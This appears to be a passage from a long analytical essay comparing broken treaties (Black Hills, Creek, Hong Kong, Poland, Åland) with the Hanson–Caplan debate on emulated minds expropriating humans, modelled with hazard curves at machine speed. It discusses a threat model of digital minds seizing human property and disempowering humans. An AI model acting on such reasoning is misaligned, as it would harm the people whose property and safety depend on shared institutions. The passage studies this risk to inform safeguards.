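The Sioux couldn't sue over the seizure until Congress passed a special act in 1920. In Scherer's account, the Court of Claims dismissed their case in 1942. The new Indian Claims Commission later found that they were owed $17.5 million without interest, but the Court of Claims ruled that its 1942 decision barred the claim. Congress passed another special act in 1978 to allow a new hearing. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million plus interest from 1877, because the government had taken property without the just compensation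 that the Fifth Amendment requires. The Sioux won 103 years after the seizure, under the Constitution rather than the treaty, and only because the government they were suing had twice allowed the courts to hear their claim.

The method of calculating interest made an enormous difference. At 5% simple interest, the award comes to

$17.1 million × (1 + 0.05 × 103) ≈ $105 million,

which is close to the $102 million that PBS (2011) reports. Compound interest at the same rate would have produced about $2.6 billion.

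The Sioux have never accepted the money, because they want the land and regard taking payment as selling it. The tribal lawyer Mario Gonzalez explained in an oral history recording that the Lakota could forfeit all claims to the Hills by accepting (SDPB, 2022). The fund has kept growing in a government account. Scherer put it at more than $600 million by the late 1990s, and SDPB, South Dakota's public broadcaster, put it at $2 billion in 2022. The balance isn't public, and Nauman, in *Black Hills still not for sale*, describes even a figure above $1 billion as speculation. The Oglala government opposed CNN's request to disclose the balance, partly because publicity would increase the pressure to distribute the money.

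Compensation may deter a government from seizing land, or at least make it pay eventually. It does much less for people who want the land itself, and nothing for people who die when a rule meant to keep them alive is broken.

### Congress's power to break treaties

The Kiowa, Comanche and Apache had a similar consent clause in their 1867 Treaty of Medicine Lodge. In 1892 federal commissioners collected signatures for a sale of land, but apparently too few, and many signers said that interpreters had misled them. Congress approved an altered version of the agreement in 1900 and opened more than 2 million acres to settlers, and the Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued.

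In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override a treaty with an Indian nation by passing an ordinary law, and that judges would presume Congress had acted in good faith. The treaty's consent clause therefore bound the officials who negotiated with the Kiowa, but not Congress.

In the 1980 Sioux Nation case, the Supreme Court narrowed its 1903 ruling in Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock, which had let Congress break treaties with tribes. The Court stopped presuming that Congress had acted in good faith, and held that Congress owes compensation for taking tribal land unless it made a genuine effort to give the tribe the land's full value. But Congress kept the power to break the treaties.

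Congress must make clear that it intends to abolish a reservation, and this requirement revived a promise that almost everybody in Oklahoma had treated as no longer binding. In 1866 the United States made the Creek Nation give up the western half of its territory and guaranteed the rest as a home "forever". Congress abolished the Creek courts in 1898 and had the shared land divided into private plots, many of which soon passed to settlers. After Oklahoma became a state in 1907, its officials prosecuted crimes on the Creek land as if the reservation no longer existed.

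Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole man whom Oklahoma had convicted of sexual offences against a child, argued that the state had no right to try him because he had committed the crimes on the Creek reservation. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), five of the nine justices agreed. They reasoned that Congress had broken many promises to the Creek but had never passed a law ending the reservation. The reservation covers about 3 million acres and includes most of the city of Tulsa.

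The promise had gone unenforced for 113 years, and the Court restored only part of it. The Creek regained a reservation boundary, and federal and tribal courts took over criminal cases against Native defendants. But landowners kept their property, and the Creek did not get back the century of self-government they had lost. In 2022 the Court ruled, again by five to four, that Oklahoma could also prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations.

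### Terms that worsened as power shifted

A strong state can escape a treaty without breaking it by getting the weaker side to sign a worse one. In 1889 American commissioners persuaded more than three-quarters of Sioux men to sign away a further 9 million acres, after warning that they might get less if they refused. This time the government complied with the consent clause of the 1868 treaty.

Arthur Spirling's *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012) measures how such terms changed across almost 600 agreements between the United States and Indian nations from 1784 to 1911. American Indian magazine's *1871* mentions roughly 368 treaties ratified by 1868. Spirling's total is higher because it includes agreements that never took effect and later ones that weren't formally treaties.

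Spirling digitised the documents and had a computer compare them by the short strings of characters they share. He then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to reduce these comparisons to the one scale on which the documents differed most. Well-known examples and the words typical of each end showed that the scale ran from mild terms to harsh ones, which demanded more land and resources. He could then look for the dates at which the average agreement became harsher or milder.

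In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential in the 1820s*, Spirling (2014) finds that treaty terms began to worsen for Indian nations in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger. Historians had seen the turning point as 1871, when Congress ended formal treaty-making with Indian nations and the House of Representatives gained a say in future agreements, but Spirling found little change in terms at that date. Spirling concludes that when one side has overwhelming power, "specific institutional arrangements make little difference" to the outcome for the weaker side.

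That conclusion goes further than his evidence. The reform of 1871 changed who negotiated for the United States and was not meant to protect Indian nations. An independent court with the power to enforce treaties might have achieved more. The scale also measures how much the agreements demanded, not whether the government kept its side of them. The finding is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep a favourable agreement by renegotiating it periodically, since each new version may reflect a weaker bargaining position.

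The timing fits what we know about the balance of power. The non-Native population of the United States grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, doubling roughly every 25 years. In the 1790s the government had little money and few soldiers, and Thomas Jefferson thought it cheaper to send troops against settlers who intruded on Indian land than to fight an Indian war on their behalf. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains dates the shift in population to the years after 1812, when treaties became a way to acquire land and officials often obtained consent through fraud or duress.

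A list of broken treaties would leave out promises that were never ratified. In 1851 federal negotiators signed 18 treaties with more than a hundred nations in California. The nations agreed to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep about 8.5 million. The Senate refused to ratify any of the treaties. One of California's senators explained that the reservations contained mining land and that the whole army couldn't have kept miners out. The nations lost the 8.5 million acres as well, without payment.

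### Hong Kong

Britain's lease on most of Hong Kong ran until 1997, and Britain agreed to return the whole territory to China. The two governments signed the Sino-British Joint Declaration on 19 December 1984, and it took effect on 27 May 1985, according to the Hong Kong Yearbook's *Joint Declaration*. China promised to leave Hong Kong its capitalist economy, its courts and a high degree of autonomy. The copy published by the USC US-China Institute states that these policies would "remain unchanged for 50 years" and makes Hong Kong's own government responsible for public order.

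The people of Hong Kong were not a party to the Sino-British Joint Declaration, and Britain and China gave no court the power to settle disputes about it. Officials from both countries met in a Joint Liaison Group. According to Hong Kong's Constitutional and Mainland Affairs Bureau, the group's role was to consult on how to carry out the declaration. It stopped work at the start of 2000.

On 30 June 2020, after a year of mass protests, the standing committee of China's legislature imposed a national security law on Hong Kong without a vote in the territory's legislature. The law covers secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. It also created a security office in Hong Kong that answers to Beijing and is outside local courts' jurisdiction. The next year China cut the number of directly elected seats in Hong Kong's legislature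 from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90.

The British government called the security law a clear and serious breach. It argues that both states agreed to carry out the declaration, so China has a duty to Britain to keep the promised policies until 2047. Those policies make Hong Kong responsible for public order and guarantee freedom of speech and assembly. Since the electoral changes, Britain has said that China is in a state of "ongoing non-compliance" (*Sino-British Joint Declaration*, doc.surf's copy of a Wikipedia article). Britain had alleged an earlier serious breach over a bookseller who disappeared from Hong Kong in late 2015 and turned up in mainland China.

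Chinese officials have said since 2014 that the treaty no longer has effect. They argue that it dealt with the handover, and that the fifty-year policies were China's own declaration, which China fulfilled by writing them into the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution. They conclude that Britain has no right to supervise what happens there. They add that every central government is responsible for national security, and that Hong Kong had failed for 23 years to pass the security legislation the Basic Law required. They say the new law restored order and left the common-law courts and the market economy in place.

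Britain's argument that the treaty still applies is the stronger one, because a fifty-year promise would have been pointless if it expired on the day it was due to begin. It is less clear whether the security law broke the treaty, which reserves defence and foreign affairs to Beijing and doesn't discuss national security separately. But a security office outside the jurisdiction of local courts is hard to reconcile with the treaty's clause on public order.

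China's reasons for restraint had also weakened. Hong Kong's economy was about 18% the size of the mainland's in 1997 but only about 2% by 2020. Britain could not compel China, so it offered residents a way to leave. Since January 2021, those with British National (Overseas) status have been able to move to the United Kingdom with their families and later apply for citizenship, and well over 100,000 people have moved.

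### Poland's minorities and the Åland Islands

After the First World War, the League of Nations guaranteed treaties that promised rights to minorities in several European countries. The Allied powers made Poland sign one on 28 June 1919 as a condition of accepting the new state. About a third of Poland's people belonged to minorities, mainly Ukrainians, Jews, Belarusians and Germans. Poland promised them equal citizenship, the use of their languages in court and schooling for their children. It could not change these terms without majority approval from the League's Council. Minorities could send petitions to Geneva, but only a government with a seat on the Council could formally raise a violation.

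Poland soon committed the first clear breach by evicting German settlers from their farms. In 1923 the League's court, the Permanent Court of International Justice, advised that the evictions violated the treaty. In 1930 Polish police and soldiers answered a campaign of sabotage by raiding Ukrainian villages, where they beat people and wrecked property. The Council took more than a year to deal with petitions about the raids and did not condemn Poland.

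In September 1934 Poland's foreign minister, Józef Beck, told the League that Poland would stop cooperating with its supervision of how minorities were treated until every state accepted the same duties. His complaint had some merit, since the great powers had imposed these duties on new and defeated states but not on themselves. Beck said that Polish law still protected the minorities. The treaty had no withdrawal clause, and Poland never lawfully ended it. The UN Secretariat did not conclude until 1950 that the interwar minority obligations had mostly lapsed.

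The worst harm came from Germany, which the treaty didn't bind. It invaded Poland in 1939 and murdered about three million Polish Jews. Even a reliable promise from one's own government offers no protection if another power conquers the country.

Åland is a group of Swedish-speaking islands between Sweden and Finland. When Finland became independent in 1917, most islanders wanted to join Sweden. The Council of the League of Nations awarded the islands to Finland in June 1921 but required it to guarantee the islanders' language and culture. Within days, Finland and Sweden agreed that the islands would have self-government and Swedish-language schools, and that outsiders would face limits on buying land and voting in local elections. Later that year, ten states agreed to keep Åland neutral and free of military bases.

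The League of Nations dissolved in 1946, but Finland expanded Åland's autonomy in 1951 and again in 1991. Finland's parliament can't change the autonomy law without the consent of Åland's parliament. When Finland joined the European Union, the islanders voted separately and obtained special terms that preserved their restrictions on land ownership. They complain about the state, for instance when Finnish authorities fail to provide documents in Swedish, but in the 105 years since the agreement Finland has done nothing comparable to the seizure of the Black Hills.

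### Breach and formal end

The table counts from the year of each promise, except for Hong Kong, where it counts from the 1997 handover. Deciding which breach was the first serious one involves some judgement.

| Promise | Outside guarantor | What the stronger side could gain | Years to first serious breach | Years to formal end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hills, 1868 | None | Gold and land | 7 | 9 |
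| Kiowa, Comanche and Apache land, 1867 | None | Farmland | 33 | 33 |
| Creek reservation, 1866 | None | Farmland and control of the territory | 32 | None after 160 |
| Hong Kong, 1997 | Britain | Political control | 18 or 23 (Britain); none (China) | None yet (Britain); 0 (China) |
| Poland's minorities, 1919 | League of Nations | Farmland and control of border regions | 4 | 15, when Poland rejected supervision |
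| Åland, 1921 | League of Nations and Sweden | Little | None after 105 | None after 105 |

By formal dates alone, the Creek reservation looks even more durable than Åland's autonomy, although the Creek lost their courts after 32 years and most of their land soon afterwards. The gap between losing the land in practice and losing it in law was much smaller for the Black Hills, because Congress legalised the seizure within two years of Grant's decision to let the miners in. Such a gap can help the weaker people later, since the Creek could not have won in 2020 if Congress had formally abolished their reservation. But the victory came too late for everyone who had lost their land, and the formal end date of a promise is a poor guide to when a person needed to worry.

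An outside guarantor doesn't seem to be enough to make such a promise last. The League backed both Poland's promise and Finland's, but only Finland's lasted. Sweden may have made more difference in Åland, because it cared about the islanders and had accepted that the islands were Finnish. Germany also supported the German minority in Poland, but it wanted Polish territory, so its support gave Poles a reason to see the minority as a threat. Britain cared about Hong Kong but had far less power than China.

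The value of what could be taken fits the outcomes better. Åland has less than 1% of Finland's population and no gold. Its location mattered to navies, but the ten-state agreement reduced the temptation to use it. The Black Hills became much more valuable after the United States made its promise, and one mine there, the Homestake, eventually produced about 40 million ounces of gold. A guarantee to humans could face the same strain if digital minds came to need land or electricity that humans owned.

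Finland also had its own reasons to comply. It had gained undisputed sovereignty over the islands in return for their autonomy. Many mainland Finns also speak Swedish as their first language, so a government that attacked Åland's rights would have offended its own voters as well as Sweden, a friendly neighbour. The Sioux had no comparable allies among American voters in 1877. They had a consent clause much like Åland's, but Congress could override it with an ordinary law, while Finland wrote Åland's clause into the rules that bind its parliament.

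## Caplan and Hanson on whether emulated minds would expropriate humans

The economist Robin Hanson thinks humans could fare better among emulated minds than the Sioux did in the United States, because humans and emulated minds would share courts, banks and governments. His colleague Bryan Caplan replied that even a tiny risk becomes large if it recurs often enough at machine speed. They argued about this on their blogs in 2016, seven years before Bostrom and Shulman published their proposition about upheavals.

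### An economy of copied workers

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) imagines that engineers can scan a person's brain and run a working model of it on a computer. He calls this model an *em*, short for emulation. It starts with that person's memories and habits. Anyone with spare hardware can copy it and choose how fast it runs. Hanson assumes that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them, so ems stay psychologically human.

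Cheap copying drives wages down until they barely cover an em's hardware and energy. Humans can't live on such wages, so they all have to retire. But they start out owning all the capital, and Hanson expects the economy to double about every month, which would quickly make humans rich as a group. In a talk about the book, Hanson warns that people who own little besides their ability to work could starve unless they arrange insurance or a share of other people's wealth beforehand.

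Hanson's best guess is that a typical em runs 1,000 times as fast as a human (k = 1,000). Faster ems would have to sit closer together to talk without noticeable delays, and much slower ones would see their jobs change before their careers were over. Extrapolating from earlier eras of growth, he expects the em era to last only a year or two of calendar time, or one to two thousand subjective years for a typical em society.

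### The comparison with retirees

Retired people today own a lot and produce little, yet workers don't kill them and take their property. In the passage that Caplan quotes on the economics website Econlib, Hanson says this is because robbing retirees would threaten the legal, financial and political systems everybody relies on, and because many workers have direct social ties to retired people. He hopes ems would treat humans the same way for the same reasons.

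Hanson admits that the comparison is imperfect, since workers today expect to retire and ems don't expect to become human. But ems would retire too. After perhaps a subjective century of work, their minds would be too inflexible to compete with younger ones, and they would live on slowly and cheaply. If the courts cancelled every share that a human owned, an em with savings would have to wonder whether retired ems were next, which would give it a selfish reason to defend human property.

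Hanson writes that ems "may be reluctant" to expropriate humans if the two groups rely on the same or closely connected institutions and if many ems keep social ties to humans, so he recommends mixing em and human institutions. In an earlier post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he compared living among very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. He argued that a retiree should care less about the residents' values than about whether they obey the law, and above all whether they settle their own disputes by the same law that protects the retiree.

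### Caplan's 40%

Caplan's objection takes two sentences. An em society experiences millennia in one human year, so even if each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year is around 40%. He doesn't give the number of generations, but we can recover it:

1 − 0.995ⁿ = 0.40, which gives n = ln 0.60 / ln 0.995 ≈ 102.

At 25 years each, 102 generations take about 2,550 subjective years. That fits "millennia", but it is two and a half times Hanson's typical speed. At k = 1,000 there are 40 generations in a calendar year, and the chance is

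1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Hanson expects most ems to experience a thousand years in two calendar years. That would make k only 500 and the yearly chance a little under 10%.

Twenty-five years is also the length of a human generation. In Hanson's scenario, em children are rare, and employers mostly replace ageing workers with younger copies. If a generation is instead a working life of one subjective century, only ten pass in a calendar year at k = 1,000, and the chance falls to about 5%. The table shows how much the yearly result depends on both assumptions.

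| Assumed risk per generation | 10 generations a year | 40 generations a year | 102 generations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 18% | 40% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | 99% |

Caplan assumed the 0.5% figure, rather than measuring it, to show how quickly a small risk accumulates. With 25-year generations, it amounts to one expropriation in about 5,000 subjective years, and no historical record could confirm a rate that low for a society like this one. The safety of today's retirees is also weak evidence for such a low rate. A country that has respected their property for a century has been through only four generations, and it would have an 81% chance of going that long without an expropriation even if the risk were 5% per generation.

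Caplan doesn't expect the expropriation to happen either. He thinks people would choose to copy humble, docile workers, who would pose no serious threat. In a later summary on Econlib, he says that humans will stay in charge as long as AIs are "psychologically robot-like", and that the danger arises only if ems are as human as Hanson supposes. The 40% is therefore an argument against combining Hanson's premises with his hope, rather than Caplan's own forecast.

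### Hanson's answer

Caplan quotes Hanson's reply in another Econlib post. Hanson says Caplan has misread him as offering more reassurance than he can. He had called the survival of human property "a reasonable hope", which is quite different from telling readers not to worry. He adds that even if humans survive the year or two of the em era, he can say little about what might happen afterwards.

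In this reply, Hanson doesn't dispute the 0.5%, the number of generations or the multiplication. Caplan noticed, and wrote back that his argument implied humans would probably be wiped out one year into the em era. He asked, "Is my argument wrong? If so, why?" Hanson's later account of the dispute, *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, lists Caplan's three main points as economic growth, the docility of ems and slavery, and leaves out expropriation.

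Caplan's second version claims more than his first, though. A 40% chance is less than even, and at 0.5% per generation the chance passes one half only after 138 generations. That takes about sixteen months at the speed implied by his figure and three and a half years at k = 1,000. By then Hanson's em era would be over. Caplan also moved from expropriation to extermination, and a group can lose its property and survive. That distinction is less reassuring here than usual, because humans who can't earn wages would have nothing to live on once their investments were gone.

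Hanson's own book contains a milder form of the objection. According to its summary, "em civilization instabilities" limit the expected lifespan of slow em retirees and of humans, who are naturally slow. Hanson and Caplan therefore agree that speed adds to the danger but disagree about how much.

### Whether each generation brings a fresh risk

Multiplying 0.995 by itself 102 times is correct only if the risk stays at 0.5% no matter how many generations have already left humans alone, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does.

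The 0.5% might express uncertainty about what kind of society ems would form. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that they form a hostile one, with a 5% risk in every generation, and a nine in ten chance that they form one with no risk at all. The first generation still has a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans. But over 102 generations the total is

0.1 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰²) ≈ 10%,

a quarter of Caplan's figure, and it can never exceed 10% however long the era lasts. Each peaceful generation is evidence that ems have formed the safe kind of society, whereas Caplan's formula learns nothing from it.

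Hanson's scenario makes this dependence likely. He expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred very productive people, so each new generation would consist largely of the same personalities as the last. If those people respected human property in the first generation, they would probably still do so in the tenth. But copies of one person form what Hanson calls a clan, whose members trust each other more than members of today's families do, and coalitions of a few large clans may dominate politics. Such a coalition could organise to seize human property far more easily than millions of strangers could.

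Caplan thinks the risk would rise. He argues that within a few of their own generations, ems would develop a separate identity and social network, which he regards as preconditions for violent conflict between groups. Hanson's summary partly supports him, since the divisions it lists in em society include one between ems who remember the human era and ems who don't. If the risk began at 0.1%, a fifth of Caplan's figure, and rose by 0.1 percentage points with each generation, the chance of expropriation over 40 generations would be about 56%. Dependence between generations can therefore push the total well above Caplan's figure or below it.

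Hanson has suggested using contracts to keep loyalties from drifting. The philosopher David Chalmers's ideal is a proof that AI systems, and any systems they create, will always have benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve specific loyalties. This might work while the courts are sound. But ems would presumably run those courts, and humans could pay only while they still had property, so the contracts would be weakest when humans most needed them.

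### How much a short era helps

If the em era lasts two years at k = 1,000, humans are exposed to 80 generations. At Caplan's 0.5% risk per generation, the chance of expropriation is 33%. To keep that chance below 1%, the risk per generation would have to be below about 1 in 8,000.

The risk might accumulate with economic disruption rather than with generations. Hanson points out that ems would find their world more stable than we find ours. With a monthly doubling and k = 1,000, their economy takes about 83 subjective years to double, compared with roughly 15 years for ours. The twelve doublings in a calendar year match about 180 years of modern growth, or seven human generations. If expropriation tends to follow economic disruption, applying 0.5% to each of those generations gives a risk of between 3% and 4% for the year. That is much lower than 18%, but still high for a single year.

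The era's short length does not protect humans after it ends. A thirty-year-old might have fifty years left to live, and only two of them would fall within the period Hanson describes. He told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that humans and retired ems would both care greatly about what followed it. In his talk he advised the audience to worry more about not knowing what comes next than about whether ems would leave humans in peace. So Hanson is willing to predict only that year or two, and Caplan's objection also applies to the years after it.

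### When humans no longer contribute anything

Trade is a common reason to expect peace between humans and digital minds. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that under present law humans and AIs are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying it, although the conflict would do both great harm. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Humans and AIs could then make many small, mutually beneficial deals over a long period, and each side would have something to lose by attacking.

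A rough formula shows what happens to this incentive when humans stop working. Let v be the yearly benefit that ems get from dealing with humans, δ the weight they give to next year compared with this one, c the damage that a seizure would do to their own institutions, and g the value of what they could take. Ems then do better by leaving humans alone if

v / (1 − δ) + c > g.

Salib and Goldstein's remedy works mainly through v, which is close to zero in Hanson's scenario. Humans earn no wages, and at k = 1,000 an em who waits one minute for a human's answer experiences a wait of almost 17 hours. Caplan calls humans in this scenario "true rentiers". Their factories and land would remain useful, but ems could take these and would not need the owners. The outcome then depends on c, the damage to shared institutions, which is also the basis of Hanson's argument about retirees.

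The temptation, g, may shrink over time relative to the ems' own wealth. Hanson expects total human wealth to rise fast while the human share falls. If humans begin with 90% of all wealth, and their wealth doubles nine times in a year while the whole economy doubles twelve times, they end the year about 500 times richer but with only 11% of the total. Seizing all human wealth would multiply the ems' wealth by ten at the start of the year, but would increase it by only about an eighth at the end.

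Social ties between ems and humans could fade faster than humans' share of wealth shrinks. At a speedup of k = 1,000, a century-long career takes about five weeks, so many of the first ems, who remember being human, would have retired while humans still owned nearly three-quarters of all wealth.

Caplan also points out that humans would own most of the economy and so be "ultimately in charge", as shareholders are of a company whose workers outnumber them. When a similar suggestion came up in the comments under Caplan's first post, Hanson asked how much control stockholders really have over public firms. Shareholders can dismiss a board only because courts and police will back them, and in the em era both would be staffed largely by ems.

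It also matters which ems would be harmed by damaged institutions. *The case for AI property rights* argues that an AI with wages and property has a stake in the legal order, whereas one with no legal standing has "nothing to lose but its chains". But most of Hanson's ems earn barely enough to exist, and many are short-term copies that last a few hours. Clans, firms and retired ems would own most of the savings. They would have good reason to resist a general attack on property, but they might accept one confined to humans if they trusted it to stop there. Retired ems would have the most to fear if it spread.

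## The measured rates converted to calendar time

Measured rates from the records of constitutions, treaties and precedents can replace Caplan's assumed 0.5% per generation. We assume for now, as rescaling requires, that every cause of institutional change speeds up by the same factor k.

Forecasting one calendar year at k = 1,000 requires extending the survival curve to a thousand years, far past the end of the record. Reasonable ways of extending it give very different answers.

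### Three curves through one record

Elkins and colleagues estimated in 2007 that half of all constitutions end by age 18 and that 19% survive to age 50. Three simple formulas come close to this. The simplest is a constant hazard:

S(t) = e^(−0.0385t).

The yearly risk is (ln 2)/18, or 3.85%, at every age, so a constitution that has lasted a century is no safer than a new one.

A *Weibull curve* lets the hazard change smoothly with age:

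S(t) = e^(−(t/27.6)^0.855).

The exponent 0.855 is the curve's shape parameter. A value of 1 would give a constant hazard, and any value below 1 gives a hazard that falls with age. Here the hazard falls slowly, from 5.0% at age one to 2.8% at age 50, and it would still be 1.8% at age 1,000.

The most optimistic formula is

S(t) = 18/(18 + t).

In this model, a constitution's annual hazard at age t is 1/(18 + t), which is 5.6% when it is new, 1.5% at age 50 and 0.1% at age 1,000. Its median remaining life is its present age plus 18 years, so a new constitution has a median of 18 years left and a fifty-year-old one has 68. This is a version of the *Lindy effect*, the tendency of things that have already lasted longer to last longer into the future. The name comes from a New York deli, through a 1964 anecdote about predicting how long comedians' careers would last. In *The Lindy Effect*, the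 Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2023) asks whether we should expect a book that has been in print for three years to go out of print before one that has been in print for three hundred.

The median is a safer summary of this curve than the mean, because a few institutions that last almost forever make the mean remaining life infinite at every age.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull curve | Lindy curve |
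|---|---|---|---|
| In force at age 2 (record: about 93%) | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| In force at age 50 (record: 19%) | 14.6% | 19% | 26.5% |
| Lasts one calendar year at k = 10 | 68% | 66% | 64% |
| Lasts one calendar year at k = 100 | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| Lasts one calendar year at k = 1,000 | 2 in 10¹⁷ | 4.5 in 10¹⁰ | 1.8% |

The Weibull curve matches the record at ages 18 and 50 because we set its two parameters to match those points, so the match is not evidence for the curve. The other curves have one parameter each, which we set to match the median. At age 50 the record lies between those curves, and at age two the constant-hazard curve fits best.

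The hazard Elkins reported on I-CONnect in 2009 provides another check. It falls by about a quarter between ages 15 and 50, while the Weibull hazard falls by 16% and the Lindy hazard by half. The actual decline again seems to lie between the two, though the 2009 hazard at age 15 is lower than on any of the three curves.

### Where the curves part

At k = 10 the choice of curve hardly matters for the first calendar year, because ten subjective years fall well inside the record. The most and least optimistic forecasts differ by a factor of seven at k = 100 and by a factor of about a thousand trillion at k = 1,000.

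We can't settle this with data on fifty-year lifespans, because small errors in those data become very large when extrapolated to age 1,000. The 2007 paper's other figure for survival to age 50 is 25%, six percentage points higher than the one we used. If we refit the Weibull curve to it, the shape becomes 0.68, and the chance of lasting a calendar year at k = 1,000 rises more than 50,000-fold, from 4.5 in 10 billion to about 1 in 40,000.

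The same difficulty arises with data on AI agents. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* discusses Gus Hamilton's analysis of how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths. Hamilton compared a Weibull curve with a log-logistic curve, the family to which 18/(18 + t) belongs. The log-logistic fitted only slightly better, but the two curves gave very different estimates of how short a task must be for agents to succeed 99% of the time. The Weibull estimate was one-twentieth of the log-logistic one. Ord leaned slightly towards the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance, but thought the bigger lesson might be that nobody knows which is right.

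A better record of old constitutions would help a little. The curves give different shares of constitutions reaching a hundred years (2%, 5% and 15%), so a careful count of those that did might rule out one of the curves. But at k = 1,000, a hundred subjective years pass in 37 days. We would still have to extend any remaining curve to ten times the age of the evidence.

If we average the forecasts with equal weight on each curve, a constitution's chance of lasting a calendar year at k = 1,000 is about 0.6%, and practically all of it comes from the Lindy curve. Ord points out that the economist Martin Weitzman found the same pattern in discount rates: when we are unsure which constant rate is right, the lowest one increasingly determines the average over time. The averaged forecast for one calendar year therefore depends almost entirely on how likely we think the Lindy curve is to be right.

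On all three curves, a new constitution would still almost certainly end within the year. But if 192 states adopted new constitutions on the same day and then ran at k = 1,000, we should expect three or four of those constitutions to be in force a year later on the Lindy curve, and none on the other two.

The predictions differ more for an institution that is already old. The American constitution was 236 years old in 2025. On the Lindy curve, it would have about a 20% chance of lasting another thousand subjective years, and its median remaining life would be 254 subjective years, or 93 calendar days at k = 1,000. On the Weibull curve, the chance is 3 in a billion and the median is 31 years, or 11 days. With a constant hazard, the median is 18 years, or less than a week, the same as for a new constitution.

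### Why old institutions look safer

A falling hazard may mean that age strengthens constitutions, but the average can also fall when none of them is getting any stronger.

Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, describe a population of two kinds. One kind starts as 80% of the population and has a constant hazard of 6% a year. The other has a constant hazard of 1% a year. They had in mind cases such as released prisoners, some reformed and some incorrigible, but we can apply their numbers to 1,000 constitutions.

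| Age | Fragile ones left | Robust ones left | Average yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 5.0% |
| 18 | 272 | 167 | 4.1% |
| 50 | 40 | 121 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 2 | 74 | 1.1% |

The average hazard falls by more than three-quarters in a century because the fragile constitutions fail first, even though each constitution's own hazard stays constant. By coincidence, these numbers also come close to the real record, with 44% still in force at age 18 and 16% at age 50. After a thousand years, about 9 constitutions in a million would remain, a fourth forecast that lies between the Weibull and Lindy curves.

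Real constitutions are a mixed population, with average lifespans that differ greatly by region and also vary by period. Elkins and colleagues give an average of 21 years for constitutions up to the First World War and 12 years since. After controlling for other risks, they estimate that the hazard for constitutions adopted since 1945 is 1.72 times that of constitutions adopted before 1919. Pooling two centuries of data may therefore make a constitution written today look more durable than it is.

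A mixture can also produce a hazard that rises before it falls, like the peak at age 15 that Elkins compared with divorce. Vaupel and Yashin also use divorce as an example. If some marriages grow shakier every year and others are immune, the divorce rate climbs as the shaky ones weaken, then drops once most of them have ended. This can happen without any couple getting through a difficult phase and coming out stronger. Constitutions could follow the same pattern, so the peak is poor evidence that a constitution becomes established after about 20 years.

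Ord extends the argument from two kinds of institution to a continuous range, showing that if every hazard between zero and some maximum is equally common, the average survival curve eventually behaves like the Lindy curve. This holds even if each institution's own hazard rises over time, as long as it rises no faster than a power of its age. Each constitution could therefore become more outdated and more likely to be replaced every year, while the replacement rate among the surviving constitutions as a group fell with age.

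We can get the exact curve 18/(18 + t) from a slightly different mixture. Let each constitution have its own constant hazard h, with low hazards more common than high ones, according to the density 18e^(−18h). The average hazard at the start is 1/18. Averaging over all the constitutions gives

∫₀^∞ 18e^(−18h) · e^(−ht) dh = 18/(18 + t).

The same density shows that the 1.8% forecast at k = 1,000 depends on a small group of extremely durable constitutions, since hardly any others would last a thousand years. In this mixture, 1.8% of constitutions have an annual hazard below one in a thousand. We have no good way to confirm that such constitutions exist. The oldest has lasted 236 years, but a constitution with an annual hazard of five in a thousand would last that long almost a third of the time.

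Ord notes that if every institution carries some minimum risk, the Lindy effect eventually fades and survival falls exponentially. Suppose every constitution has a hazard of at least 1% a year, because conquest or civil war can end even the best of them. Adding this minimum to the mixture, while keeping the median at 18 years, leaves 21% in force at age 50, which is closer to the record than the original Lindy curve. It also lowers the chance of lasting a calendar year at k = 1,000 from 1.8% to about one in a million.

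Whether institutions grow stronger with age, or the fragile ones just fail sooner, matters to people who rely on a new protective norm. If institutions grow stronger, the norm is most at risk in its early years, and humans could concentrate on defending it until it matures. Otherwise, the norm is fragile or robust from the start, and waiting does not strengthen it. In the two-kind example, a charter that has lasted fifty subjective years has a 75% chance of being the robust kind, up from 20% at the start. In a society at k = 1,000, those fifty years would take 18 calendar days. But even a charter known to be robust would have a median of only 69 subjective years left, or 25 more calendar days.

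Ord suggests telling the two explanations apart by repeating experiments on the same object. We can't rerun a constitution, but the closest equivalent is a country that has written many of them. The Dominican Republic's 29 constitutions since 1844 lasted about six years each on average, which suggests that much of the fragility comes from the country and affects each new text. If so, a robust constitution copied into a fragile society might not stay robust.

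### Constitutions or treaties as the yardstick

So far, the forecasts all treat the end of a national constitution as the event to worry about. They are far more hopeful if we use treaty withdrawals instead, because the lower estimate from Schmidt's count of unilateral exits is about 0.03% a year. The table applies this and other measured rates as constant hazards.

| Event | Rate per subjective year | Median wait at k = 1,000 | Chance that it doesn't happen in one calendar year at k = 1,000 |
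|---|---|---|---|
| A country replaces its constitution | 3.85% | 6.6 days | 2 in 10¹⁷ |
| A state leaves a treaty, higher estimate | 0.1% | 8 months | 37% |
| The Supreme Court overrules a modern precedent | 0.07% | 1 year | 50% |
| A state leaves a treaty, lower estimate | 0.03% | 2.3 years | 74% |

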